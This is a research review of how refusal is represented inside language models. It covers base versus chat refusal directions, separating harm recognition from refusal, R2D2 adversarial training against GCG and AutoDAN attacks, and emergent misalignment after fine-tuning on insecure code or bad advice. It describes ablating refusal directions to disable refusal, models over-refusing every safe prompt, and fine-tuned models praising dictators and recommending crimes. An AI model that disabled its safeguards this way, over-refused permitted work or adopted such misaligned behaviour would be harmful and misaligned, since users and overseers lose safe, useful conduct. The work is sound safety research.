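The example assumes that the model doesn't compute g from h. If it did, removing h at every layer, as Du and colleagues did with their directions, would stop g from rising. Qwen may compute g from h. In Llama and Gemma, either information about harm reaches the refusal mechanism by another route, or the base direction is a bad estimate of the direction those models use.

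In some base models, the direction is readable and also affects behavior. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, steered base models with directions from their chat versions. Without steering, three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for the chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat direction made the base model refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and removing it nearly eliminated refusal. Unlike the base model in the example above, where a push along g would do nothing, these two must already have had some mechanism that responds to the chat direction.

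In Gemma, the chat model's direction controls refusal in the base model, but the base model's direction does not control refusal in the chat model. Both findings would make sense if the base direction mixes harm with refusal. The researchers label prompts as harmful or harmless regardless of how the model responds. Because the base model refuses only sometimes, its difference of means may mostly reflect harm and only slightly reflect refusal. The chat model's difference contains much more refusal, so removing the base direction from the chat model would leave most of the refusal component in place. Steering strength can't explain why this removal fails, because removing a direction has the same effect whatever its length. Comparing harmful requests that the base model refused with harmful requests that it accepted would hold harm constant and give a cleaner base direction.

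How much a base model refuses also depends on its training data and its prompt. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained on text from after ChatGPT's release, which probably included chatbot refusals, so Kissane and colleagues tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements, and removing the refusal direction did not suppress its refusals. Adding the base model's own direction often produced a different kind of refusal, in which the model claimed not to understand the request or to be incapable of it. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, so its data may not explain these differences. In a reply below the post, one of them reported that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt and 100% with a system prompt describing a helpful assistant. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a base model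 lacks the refusal mechanism. If the pretraining data contain transcripts of assistants refusing, finding the mechanism in a base model also does not show that ordinary text produces it.

### A weak precursor in Olmo 3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal directions of the base and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B and found a cosine of 0.155. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so sampling noise doesn't explain the low value. For random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations, the cosine was below 0.070 in 95% of cases. The base model's refusal direction is therefore related to the final one, but only weakly. Comparing only the base and finished models doesn't show whether the direction was approaching its final form before post-training began.

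The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as evidence that the precursor does not grow into the final direction. All 13 checkpoints come from the third and last stage of the base model's training, a short stage that uses long documents. By then the base direction already had a cosine of at least 0.93 with its own final state, so it was unlikely to move much. Measuring the cosine over the preceding 1.4 million steps would be a much better test.

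Reblitz-Richardson compares a cosine of 0.999 for a set of moral directions, computed from moral and neutral texts, with 0.155 for the refusal direction, but the first was measured between checkpoints within the base model's training and the second across post-training. Across post-training, the cosine for the moral directions is 0.757, after a single rotation of about 40 degrees at SFT. The refusal direction's 0.155 corresponds to about 81 degrees, so a rotation shared by the whole activation space can't easily explain it. The difference may still exaggerate how unusual refusal is, because the moral directions came from tokens in the text itself, while the final refusal direction came from a marker in the chat template, whose role post-training changes more than that of most tokens. A direction unrelated to safety, measured at the same marker, would be a fairer control.

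*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal in the base version of the smaller OLMo 2 1B and a working refusal direction by the SFT checkpoint. Directions from the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints stayed aligned with the final direction. Labunets notes that this sequence can't isolate the effect of any one stage. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison with the base model for several post-training methods on three other models.

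### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

If base models recognise harm but seldom refuse, recognising harm and refusing should be separable in chat models too. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues looked at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers. They chose these tokens because chat models refused far less when the closing markers were missing.

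Zhao and colleagues sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of harmful requests it had accepted were still closer to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those of requests the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and to refused requests at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have misjudged whether the requests were harmful, in which case the representation at the end of the prompt would still be of harmfulness, but incorrect.

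They got stronger evidence from steering. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is more informative than the unchanged "No". A vector that only made the model refuse would not produce an affirmative answer, but it could produce "No" even if the model's judgment had shifted.

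Other models show a similar separation between harm and refusal. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the change in activations accompanying refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at any layer. This change was small in the early layers and grew steadily towards the late ones, while harm was detectable in the middle layers. *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B varies with depth, so measuring at a single layer can make them look more or less separate than they are.

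Separate directions can still be causally linked, and Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal in Olmo 3 depends on by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a larger share of the moral directions transferred more of the model's moral judgment, but it affected refusal little more than swapping a single harm direction did. Removing the refusal direction ended refusal and hardly changed accuracy on moral judgments (0.73 against 0.75). Refusal in Olmo 3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal depended on broader moral content, so the link may vary between models.

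Recognition of harm and refusal should develop differently over a training run. Recognition of harm should appear during pretraining, when a probe at the end of the instruction should score increasingly well on prompts matched for wording. SFT might rotate this representation along with the rest of the activation space, but a refit probe should still find it. A refusal direction should separate refused from accepted requests that are equally harmful, and its effect on behaviour should grow sharply once the training data contain refusals. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests should affect the refusal direction far more than recognition of harm, as Zhao and colleagues found.

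The link between recognizing harm and refusing needs to be measured separately. Pace and colleagues steered only the finished Olmo 3 model with their harmfulness directions. Steering each checkpoint with its own harmfulness direction, and measuring how much refusal increases, would show when recognition of harm begins to drive refusal.

### Several refusal directions in one trajectory

These comparisons all assume that each checkpoint has a single refusal direction, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions in 2025, as well as "concept cones", regions in which every direction controls refusal.

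Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. These included refusals of hate speech, questions that lack necessary information, and requests that treat the model as human. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said that it had no body. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise reports separate directions for refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety, and different reasons in the answers.

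Joad and colleagues infer that refusal has a shared core, with features for particular styles around it. The cosines alone are poor evidence for a core, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same harmless average. As with Olmo 3's harm categories, that subtraction can give unrelated categories a cosine of about ½. The similar effects of steering are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the directions' effects can't differ much at strengths where a model refuses almost every request. The one clear exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete questions, which left the refusal rate at its initial 50%.

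In Gemma, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals in a mixed set of prompts, but removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together stopped 81%. The single-category figures are surprisingly low given that Du and colleagues abolished refusal in the same model with one direction. They drew that direction and their test prompts from the same dataset, which may account for part of the gap. The 81% result supports a common component better than the cosines do.

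A mean-difference direction averages over whatever kinds of refusal the prompts elicit, which makes it hard to compare across checkpoints. Suppose a model has two perpendicular refusal components, with strengths 4 and 1 after SFT and 4 and 4 after DPO. The averaged directions are (4, 1) and (4, 4), and their cosine is 20/(√17 × √32), or about 0.86. The refusal direction appears to have turned by 31 degrees, although the only change is that the second component became stronger. Changing the mix of test prompts between checkpoints could produce the same result.

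Fitting a new direction at each checkpoint can also miss older directions that still work. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to give a model several independent ways to refuse, and tracks the directions found at different points in training. In the final version of each of three models, four to six of these directions could individually reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, and two or three could reduce it to below 10%. Ordinary post-training may not accumulate directions in this way, but if it does, a low cosine similarity between the directions from successive checkpoints would not mean that the earlier one had stopped working. Testing whether earlier directions still work requires steering later checkpoints with them, separately for each kind of refusal.

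Even a full set of refusal directions might not explain a change in refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that steering a chat model towards a compliant persona suppressed refusal through the late layers. Adding the refusal direction back at those layers restored refusal, but adding it back at an earlier layer did not. If post-training strengthened such a persona, a model could refuse less often even if its refusal directions did not change.

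## Refusal during adversarial fine-tuning of Mistral 7B

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B in two ways, only one of which trained it to resist attacks. They measured behaviour and refusal directions at five checkpoints of each run, which let them track how refusal changed during fine-tuning. Comparing only a base model with its chat version can't show this. They concluded that how far the directions rotate does not explain robustness. Later work supports this conclusion better than their own two runs do.

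### Two ways of fine-tuning one model

The first run was ordinary SFT on UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. The second used R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a training method from *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name. R2D2 keeps a pool of adversarial prompts, which request something harmful in a form meant to get past refusals. During training, an automated attack called GCG keeps revising them against the current model, so the model and the prompts change together. The training loss has three terms:

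L = −log(1 − p(harmful reply)) − log p(refusal) + L_SFT

The first term lowers the probability of the harmful reply that the attack is designed to elicit. The second raises the probability of one fixed refusal sentence. The third is the ordinary SFT loss on conversations, which is meant to keep the model useful.

In the original 500-step run, which also began from Mistral 7B, GCG attacks on the finished model succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model, so R2D2 seemed to reduce usefulness only slightly. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) later reported a problem that MT-Bench had not detected. The R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 general-knowledge questions, while Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without R2D2, refused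 none.

Lan and colleagues ran both kinds of training for 500 steps with the same random seed. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

### From refusing everything to answering attacks

To measure robustness, Lan and colleagues generated 400 GCG prompts against a single source checkpoint and tested every checkpoint on them. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Three annotators also graded answers to 60 benign requests without knowing which checkpoint had produced each answer. The first checkpoint in each run is the earliest at which the model consistently refused test prompts, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT.

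| Checkpoint | R2D2: attacks that succeed | R2D2: safe prompts refused | R2D2: benign answers at least partly helpful | SFT: attacks that succeed | SFT: safe prompts refused | SFT: benign answers at least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 0% | 64.0% | 28.4% | 75.0% |
| Step 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50.5% | 6.4% | 93.3% |
| Step 100 | 0% | 100% | not graded | 57.0% | 8.0% | not graded |
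| Step 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 58.8% | 7.6% | 98.3% |
| Step 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% | 57.8% | 7.6% | 100% |

The early R2D2 checkpoints resisted every attack, but they also refused every safe prompt, so their perfect score doesn't show that they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The second loss term is a likely cause, because the model can satisfy it by giving the fixed refusal to everything. The SFT term then gradually restored ordinary answers, and attacks began to succeed again.

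The replayed prompts make the later R2D2 checkpoints look safer than they were. When Lan and colleagues generated new GCG prompts against each checkpoint, attack success was still 0% at step 50 but rose to 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. A second automated attack, AutoDAN, succeeded 15.8% of the time at step 250 and 27.0% at step 500. They did not generate new attacks against the SFT model, so it is unclear whether R2D2 was still more robust than the SFT model at step 500.

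The 61.3% figure is also about ten times the 5.9% that *HarmBench* reported after the same number of steps, so the late loss of robustness may come from the LoRA set-up or other settings in this run rather than from R2D2 in general.

### Choosing a direction to follow

At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal without much effect on safe prompts. They computed mean-difference directions between harmful and safe prompts at five token positions after the instruction and at a fixed set of layers, leaving out the last fifth of the stack. They then removed each candidate direction and measured how much the model's predictions on safe prompts changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

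KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

P(w) is the probability of token w before the removal and Q(w) is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. A candidate qualified only if its average divergence was at most 0.10. Among those that qualified, Lan and colleagues chose the one with the highest score:

score = S_refuse + S_comply − KL

To get S_refuse, they added the direction while the model read safe prompts and computed the cosine between the resulting activations and the average activations for harmful prompts. To get S_comply, they removed the direction while the model read harmful prompts and computed the cosine with the average activations for safe prompts. Each cosine is at most 1, so a perfect score is 2.

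The KL limit excludes directions whose removal changes the model's responses to safe prompts too much, even if those responses are refusals. At step 50, a direction could therefore qualify because the model still refused everything after its removal. The score is also based on activations rather than answers, so a high-scoring direction doesn't necessarily control the model's answers.

### From layer 24 to layer 0

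In the R2D2 run, the best qualifying direction moved from a late layer to the first one between steps 100 and 250.

| R2D2 checkpoint | Layer of best direction | Token position, counted from the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 4th | 1.91 |
| Step 50 | 23 | 4th | 1.94 |
| Step 100 | 24 | 4th | 1.84 |
| Step 250 | 0 | 3rd | 1.13 |
| Step 500 | 0 | 3rd | 1.07 |

The new direction was much weaker than the old one, although Lan and colleagues describe the change as relocation. S_refuse fell from about 0.97 to 0.20, so adding the new direction to safe prompts hardly made them resemble harmful ones. Layer 0 is also an unlikely place for a decision about refusal, because only one round of attention has brought in information from the rest of the prompt by then.

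The selection rule could produce such a jump from a small change. If removing the layer 24 direction caused a divergence of 0.09 at step 100 and 0.11 at step 250, that direction would no longer qualify, and the next best candidate could be at any layer. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that late-layer directions may still separate harmful from safe prompts after they stop qualifying. The divergence and score of every candidate at every checkpoint would show whether refusal moved or the old direction's divergence just rose above the limit.

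It could exceed the limit as the model recovers its ordinary behaviour. While the model gives every prompt the same refusal with near certainty, removing one direction may barely change its predictions. Once it answers some prompts and refuses others, removing the same direction could change its predictions on safe prompts much more. The SFT run fits this explanation, because its best direction was already in an early layer at step 50, when the model refused few safe prompts. About half of the attacks on the SFT model succeeded at that step, so a best direction in an early layer is not a sign of robustness.

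The old refusal direction may still be useful after a change of layer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the refusal direction of Llama 2 7B Chat from before medical fine-tuning and wrote it into the weights of the fine-tuned model, at the layer where that model's refusal direction was found. This cut successful GCG attacks by 87%. A similar test on Mistral would add the step 100 direction to the step 500 model at several layers and measure whether it still causes refusal.

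### Removing the direction increased refusal

Lan and colleagues also removed the selected direction while the R2D2 model was answering. In a stronger version, they removed the three main directions among the candidates at the same layer. The model refused more, although it should have refused less if these directions produced refusal.

| R2D2 model | Replayed attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused | Benign answers at least partly helpful |
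|---|---|---|---|
| Step 250, unchanged | 3.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| Step 500, unchanged | 25.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% |
| Step 500, one direction removed | 0.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Step 500, three directions removed | 0% | 96.8% | 38.3% |

One possible explanation comes from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which found that harmless prompts are not centred near zero along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Removing a direction sets every prompt's value along it to zero, which may be on the refusing side. For example, if harmless prompts were centred at −6 and harmful ones at +2, and the model refused above −2, removing the direction would make it refuse every prompt. Setting the value to the harmless prompts' average instead of zero would test this explanation.

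Alternatively, interfering with layer 0 may disrupt the model's processing of the prompt, so that the model falls back on the refusal it learned at the start of R2D2. In the SFT run, which had no such training, removing three directions at step 500 lowered attack success only from 57.8% to 48.8% and barely changed refusal of safe prompts. Removing random directions at layer 0 of the R2D2 model would show whether its response depends on which direction is removed.

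Lan and colleagues conclude that a few directions control refusal but can't be separated from usefulness. This conclusion fits the results of removing three directions well. It is harder to reconcile with the results of removing one, because the modified step 500 model did better than the step 250 checkpoint on all three measures in the table. That could be a real improvement, or the replayed prompts may have failed because they were tuned to an unmodified model. Only attacks generated against the modified model could show which explanation is right.

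The attack success rates before and after removal may also come from different sets of prompts. The rates before removal match whole numbers of successes out of 400, while the 0.3% rate, reported as 0.0031, matches one success in 320. A different set of prompts could hardly explain a fall from 25% to almost zero, but it would make small changes in the SFT results unreliable.

At step 50, removing three directions eliminated refusals on XSTest but made every answer to the 60 benign requests empty or nonsensical. A lower refusal rate therefore does not by itself show that a model has become useful again.

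### Effective rank

R2D2 might have made the model robust by giving it several independent refusal directions. To look for this, Lan and colleagues stacked all the candidate directions of a checkpoint as rows of a matrix. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks such a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the strength σᵢ of each. The share of the total belonging to direction i is qᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², and

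effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

The effective rank is 1 if all the rows point the same way and 2 if two perpendicular directions have equal shares. A split of 95% to 5% gives 1.22. The value stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs, so nearly all the candidates' strength lay along one direction.

This is evidence against a large expansion, but the matrix could miss some additional refusal directions. Every row is the same comparison of harmful with safe prompts at a different layer or token, so separate directions for different kinds of refusal, like those that Joad and colleagues found, would be averaged together before the effective rank was calculated. Lan and colleagues also kept each row's original length. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so those layers probably dominate the result, and the effective rank could stay flat whatever happened in layer 0.

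R2D2's single refusal sentence may also keep the effective rank low. Labunets found that, in OLMo 2 1B, training on more varied refusal openings can raise stable rank, a related measure. But the SFT run had nearly the same effective rank without training on a fixed refusal, so the sentence can't fully explain the low rank.

### Principal angles

To measure drift, Lan and colleagues took the three strongest directions from each checkpoint's matrix and compared the space they span with the corresponding space at the first checkpoint. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For two planes that meet in a line, the first angle is zero and the second is the tilt between the planes. The formula is

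θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(Q₀ᵀQ)

The columns of Q₀ and Q form orthonormal bases for the old and new spaces, respectively, and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product of the two matrices. At step 500, the largest of the three angles was 42.6° for R2D2 and 53.3° for SFT. The SFT model had drifted further and was less robust to the replayed attacks.

The strongest of the three directions held at least 95% of the total in both runs. Principal angles weight all three equally, so the largest angle may mostly describe directions that hardly matter. The angle of the strongest direction alone would be more informative.

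Drift is also measured from different starting points in the two runs, step 5 for SFT and step 30 for R2D2, by which time R2D2 had already taught the model to refuse everything. These early steps may matter a great deal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusal directions while fine-tuning three chat models and found the sharpest drift in the first of ten passes through the data. If both of Lan and colleagues' runs were measured from the original base model, R2D2 might have drifted further.

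### Why drift is a poor safety score

In Lan and colleagues' comparison, the SFT model drifted more and resisted fewer attacks. This is evidence against the idea that more rotation makes a model more robust, and it is compatible with the more common worry that rotation makes a model less safe.

Du, Fan and colleagues make the best case for this worry. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, which raised average attack success from 6.1% to 61.2%. They then added a penalty for moving the training examples' activations along the original refusal direction. The penalty reduced drift and lowered attack success to 28.8%, or to 20.5% when they applied a stronger version only early in training. Performance on the reasoning problems did not suffer. But the penalty also restricts other changes to the activations, so the improvement may not come from keeping the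 refusal direction in place. Applying the same penalty along a random direction would be a useful control.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide much stronger evidence against using drift as a score. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on code, German summaries and science questions in succession. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. They trained the model to imitate these responses, to match the original model's predictions on them, or to do both. The table gives averages over three task orders.

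| Mistral 7B Instruct | Cosine with original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered | Difficult safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Imitating the safety answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Matching the original predictions | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The second and third rows have almost the same cosine, but one model answered most harmful requests and the other almost none. The last two rows show a similar contrast with very little rotation. The gap between imitating and matching also held across three random seeds for one task order. Both models that imitated the safety answers had low compliance but over-refused heavily, which the cosine did not predict either.

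A cosine or an angle measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, so its meaning for safety depends on how safe that starting point was. Du, Fan and colleagues began with a chat model that resisted most attacks, and fine-tuning without safety examples mostly made it less resistant. Mistral 7B Instruct already answered half of the harmful requests, so keeping it close to that state preserved much of that behaviour. The first R2D2 checkpoint refused everything, and a model that never drifted from it would have remained useless. A model's behaviour therefore needs retesting even when the drift is small.

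Measuring only one layer also makes the results harder to interpret. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using layer 12 throughout. Removing the refusal direction stopped 71% of refusals in the model that matched the original predictions, but only 6% in the model that imitated the safety answers. The second model may have come to rely on another layer or on several directions. A search across layers like Lan and colleagues' could help distinguish these explanations.

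### What the two Mistral runs leave confounded

Lan and colleagues' runs differ in both data and objective, a confound that also affects comparisons between training stages. The SFT model saw only general conversations, while R2D2 added harmful prompts, a fixed refusal, a penalty on harmful replies and continual revision of the prompts. Any of these could have produced the early over-refusal or the differences in geometry. Two further runs would largely separate these factors, one using SFT on fixed harmful prompts paired with the same refusal, and one using R2D2's losses without revising the prompts.

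Both runs used one base model and one seed, so the 11-degree difference in drift could be ordinary variation between runs. R2D2 training took about 187 GPU-hours, which makes it hard to repeat, but SFT took only about two. A few more SFT runs would have shown how much the angle varies with the seed.

The candidate layers were also fixed separately for each run, so the scores of the R2D2 and SFT directions are not on a common scale. In the R2D2 run, the layer changed, over-refusal fell and attacks began to succeed again, all between steps 100 and 250, with no full measurement between those steps. Measuring more checkpoints in that interval would show whether the layer changed before attacks began to succeed again or only after the model had started answering safe prompts again.

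## Emergent misalignment and the disputed sudden turn inside the model

Researchers have examined the order of internal and behavioural changes more closely in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful data about one subject makes a model give harmful answers about many others. A 2025 study reported that the weights learned in fine-tuning suddenly change direction when this happens. A later attempt to reproduce the result also found a change of direction, but it did not match the model's behaviour. Measurements of activations detect emergent misalignment much more reliably, though rarely before it appears in the model's answers.

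### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a pre-registered set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

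Evans (2025), one of the discoverers, suggested in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the training pushes a model towards malice in one domain while nothing in the data pushes it to stay aligned elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific mechanism, in which the training strengthens a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining. This lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but the character also behaves badly on other subjects.

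Edward Turner and colleagues later built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, which produce emergent misalignment more strongly than code does. Many studies measure it with the original eight questions. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above about 50.

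### Measuring a turn

Turner and colleagues also looked for the smallest change to a model that would cause emergent misalignment. They found that a LoRA adapter of rank 1 on a single weight matrix was enough. Such an adapter replaces the matrix W with

W + αbaᵀ

where α is a fixed scale and a and b are the vectors that training adjusts. For an input x, the adapter adds α(a·x)b to the matrix's output. It therefore reads one number from the input and writes along one direction, b.

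Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe Turner and colleagues' result as a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, describes it as the model learning the relevant directions within a narrow window of training steps. Rao and colleagues give the measure of turning at step t as

turning(t) = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

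where v is one of the adapter's vectors. The first difference points back to where the vector was five steps earlier, and the second points ahead to where it will be five steps later. On a straight path they point in opposite directions, and the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

Noise can make a straight path look as if it turns. Suppose every five steps move the vector by the same displacement s plus independent noise n. In a space of many dimensions, the cosine is then about −‖s‖²/(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²). If the noise is as long as s, the cosine is −0.5, and if it is three times as long, the cosine is −0.1. A rise towards 0 can therefore mean that the vector turned or that learning slowed until noise dominated. Rao and colleagues left out movements shorter than 0.0035, but longer movements can also consist mostly of noise.

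The measure also tracks weights, whereas the probes and directions in the earlier cases track activations. The two can differ greatly even in these small experiments. Nadaf cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which the direction added by a rank-1 adapter had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the average difference in activations between the misaligned model and the original. Later layers transform what the adapter adds, so a sudden turn in b need not produce a sudden turn in the model's representation of harm.

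### Harmful, safe and harmful again

Rao and colleagues tested the claim on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. In some runs, they trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. In others, they used the order safe, risky, safe. One set of runs used a rank-1 adapter, and another used larger, rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They saved a checkpoint every five steps and tested some of the checkpoints by collecting 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

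In the first harmful phase with the rank-1 adapter, the turning measure spiked near step 200, which reproduced part of the original finding. But Rao and colleagues saw no matching change in misalignment. In the later phases, the measure oscillated with growing swings whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They concluded that the measure gives little information about behaviour.

The mismatch at step 200 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rao and colleagues compared the turn in the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run. The two runs differ in learning rate and in the number of weights they train, so there is little reason to expect their changes to happen at the same step. Rao and colleagues also report that misalignment in the rank-1 run rose as soon as harmful training began. If that timing is exact, the behaviour changed well before the turn, which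 would be a better argument against the original claim.

The gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training data push on the weights, also spiked near step 200, this time in the rank-32 run. Rao and colleagues call this spike spurious. But the turn occurred at about the same step in a different run, so both may come from something the runs shared, such as the order of the training examples. Repeating the experiment with the examples in another order would test this.

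The oscillations in the later phases provide less evidence about the original claim, which concerned a model becoming misaligned for the first time. Once an adapter has learned a direction, safe and harmful training may only have to move it back and forth along that direction. The growing swings could also be noise, because the model has less left to learn each time it returns to the same data.

The experiment was otherwise close to the original. It used a model that Turner and colleagues had used, along with their data and rank-1 adapter settings. However, Rao and colleagues describe taking adapter vectors from every attention layer, whereas the original adapter changed a single matrix. Nadaf also points out that they report no repeated seeds, error bars or significance tests. Their results are a good reason not to treat the turn as a warning sign of misalignment. It is still unclear whether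 the turn accompanied misalignment in the original runs. The most direct test would be several rank-1 runs with behaviour measured every few steps around the turn.

### The response-length artefact

At first, the model also seemed to recover almost instantly. Five steps of safe training (40 examples) sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through a second harmful phase. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second harmful phase made the model misaligned again.

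According to their abstract, the rapid recovery itself largely disappeared after this correction. Nadaf reads the results differently, and the detailed account supports that reading. Safe training still lowered misalignment after the correction, but it no longer protected the model against further harmful training. The length difference may have mattered because 40 long answers give the model more text to imitate, and so more training, than 40 short ones.

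Another model recovered quickly in a setting where length is a less likely explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had misaligned it. Misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. They suggest that unrelated data may mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour without reversing the original training. A quick recovery can therefore be real but temporary, and testing whether it lasts requires a further round of harmful training.

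### When the behaviour changes

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides the most extensive timeline of behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, making one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. At each checkpoint they compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as misaligned once the insecure version scored significantly worse.

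Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Seven runs, each with one model and one seed, became misaligned. On average, the models in these runs had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs and 75% in the worst. Early stopping is therefore a plausible defence for this kind of data.

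The word "overtrained" in the title is a little misleading, because misalignment appeared after the model had mostly learned the task, but not always late in training. In both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40, when the model had nearly mastered the task. Its task score had saturated by then, so it couldn't be used to track what else the model was learning. The measured onset also depends on the number of test prompts, because a small, gradual decline in alignment becomes statistically significant only once it has grown. A larger set of prompts would probably detect the decline earlier.

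With medical data, by contrast, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 39% of task learning, and none could keep 90% of the task performance while avoiding misalignment. Some of the test prompts concern human safety, so they overlap with what reckless medical advice teaches directly, and the result partly measures how well the models learned the training task itself.

Training on financial advice may affect a model more like training on medical advice than training on code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a model with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, across several models and datasets, misalignment rose fairly smoothly as the loss fell. This is evidence against a sharp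 switch, but it isn't decisive, because misalignment is plotted against loss rather than training steps. If the loss drops within a few steps, misalignment can rise suddenly during training and still look smooth on the plot.

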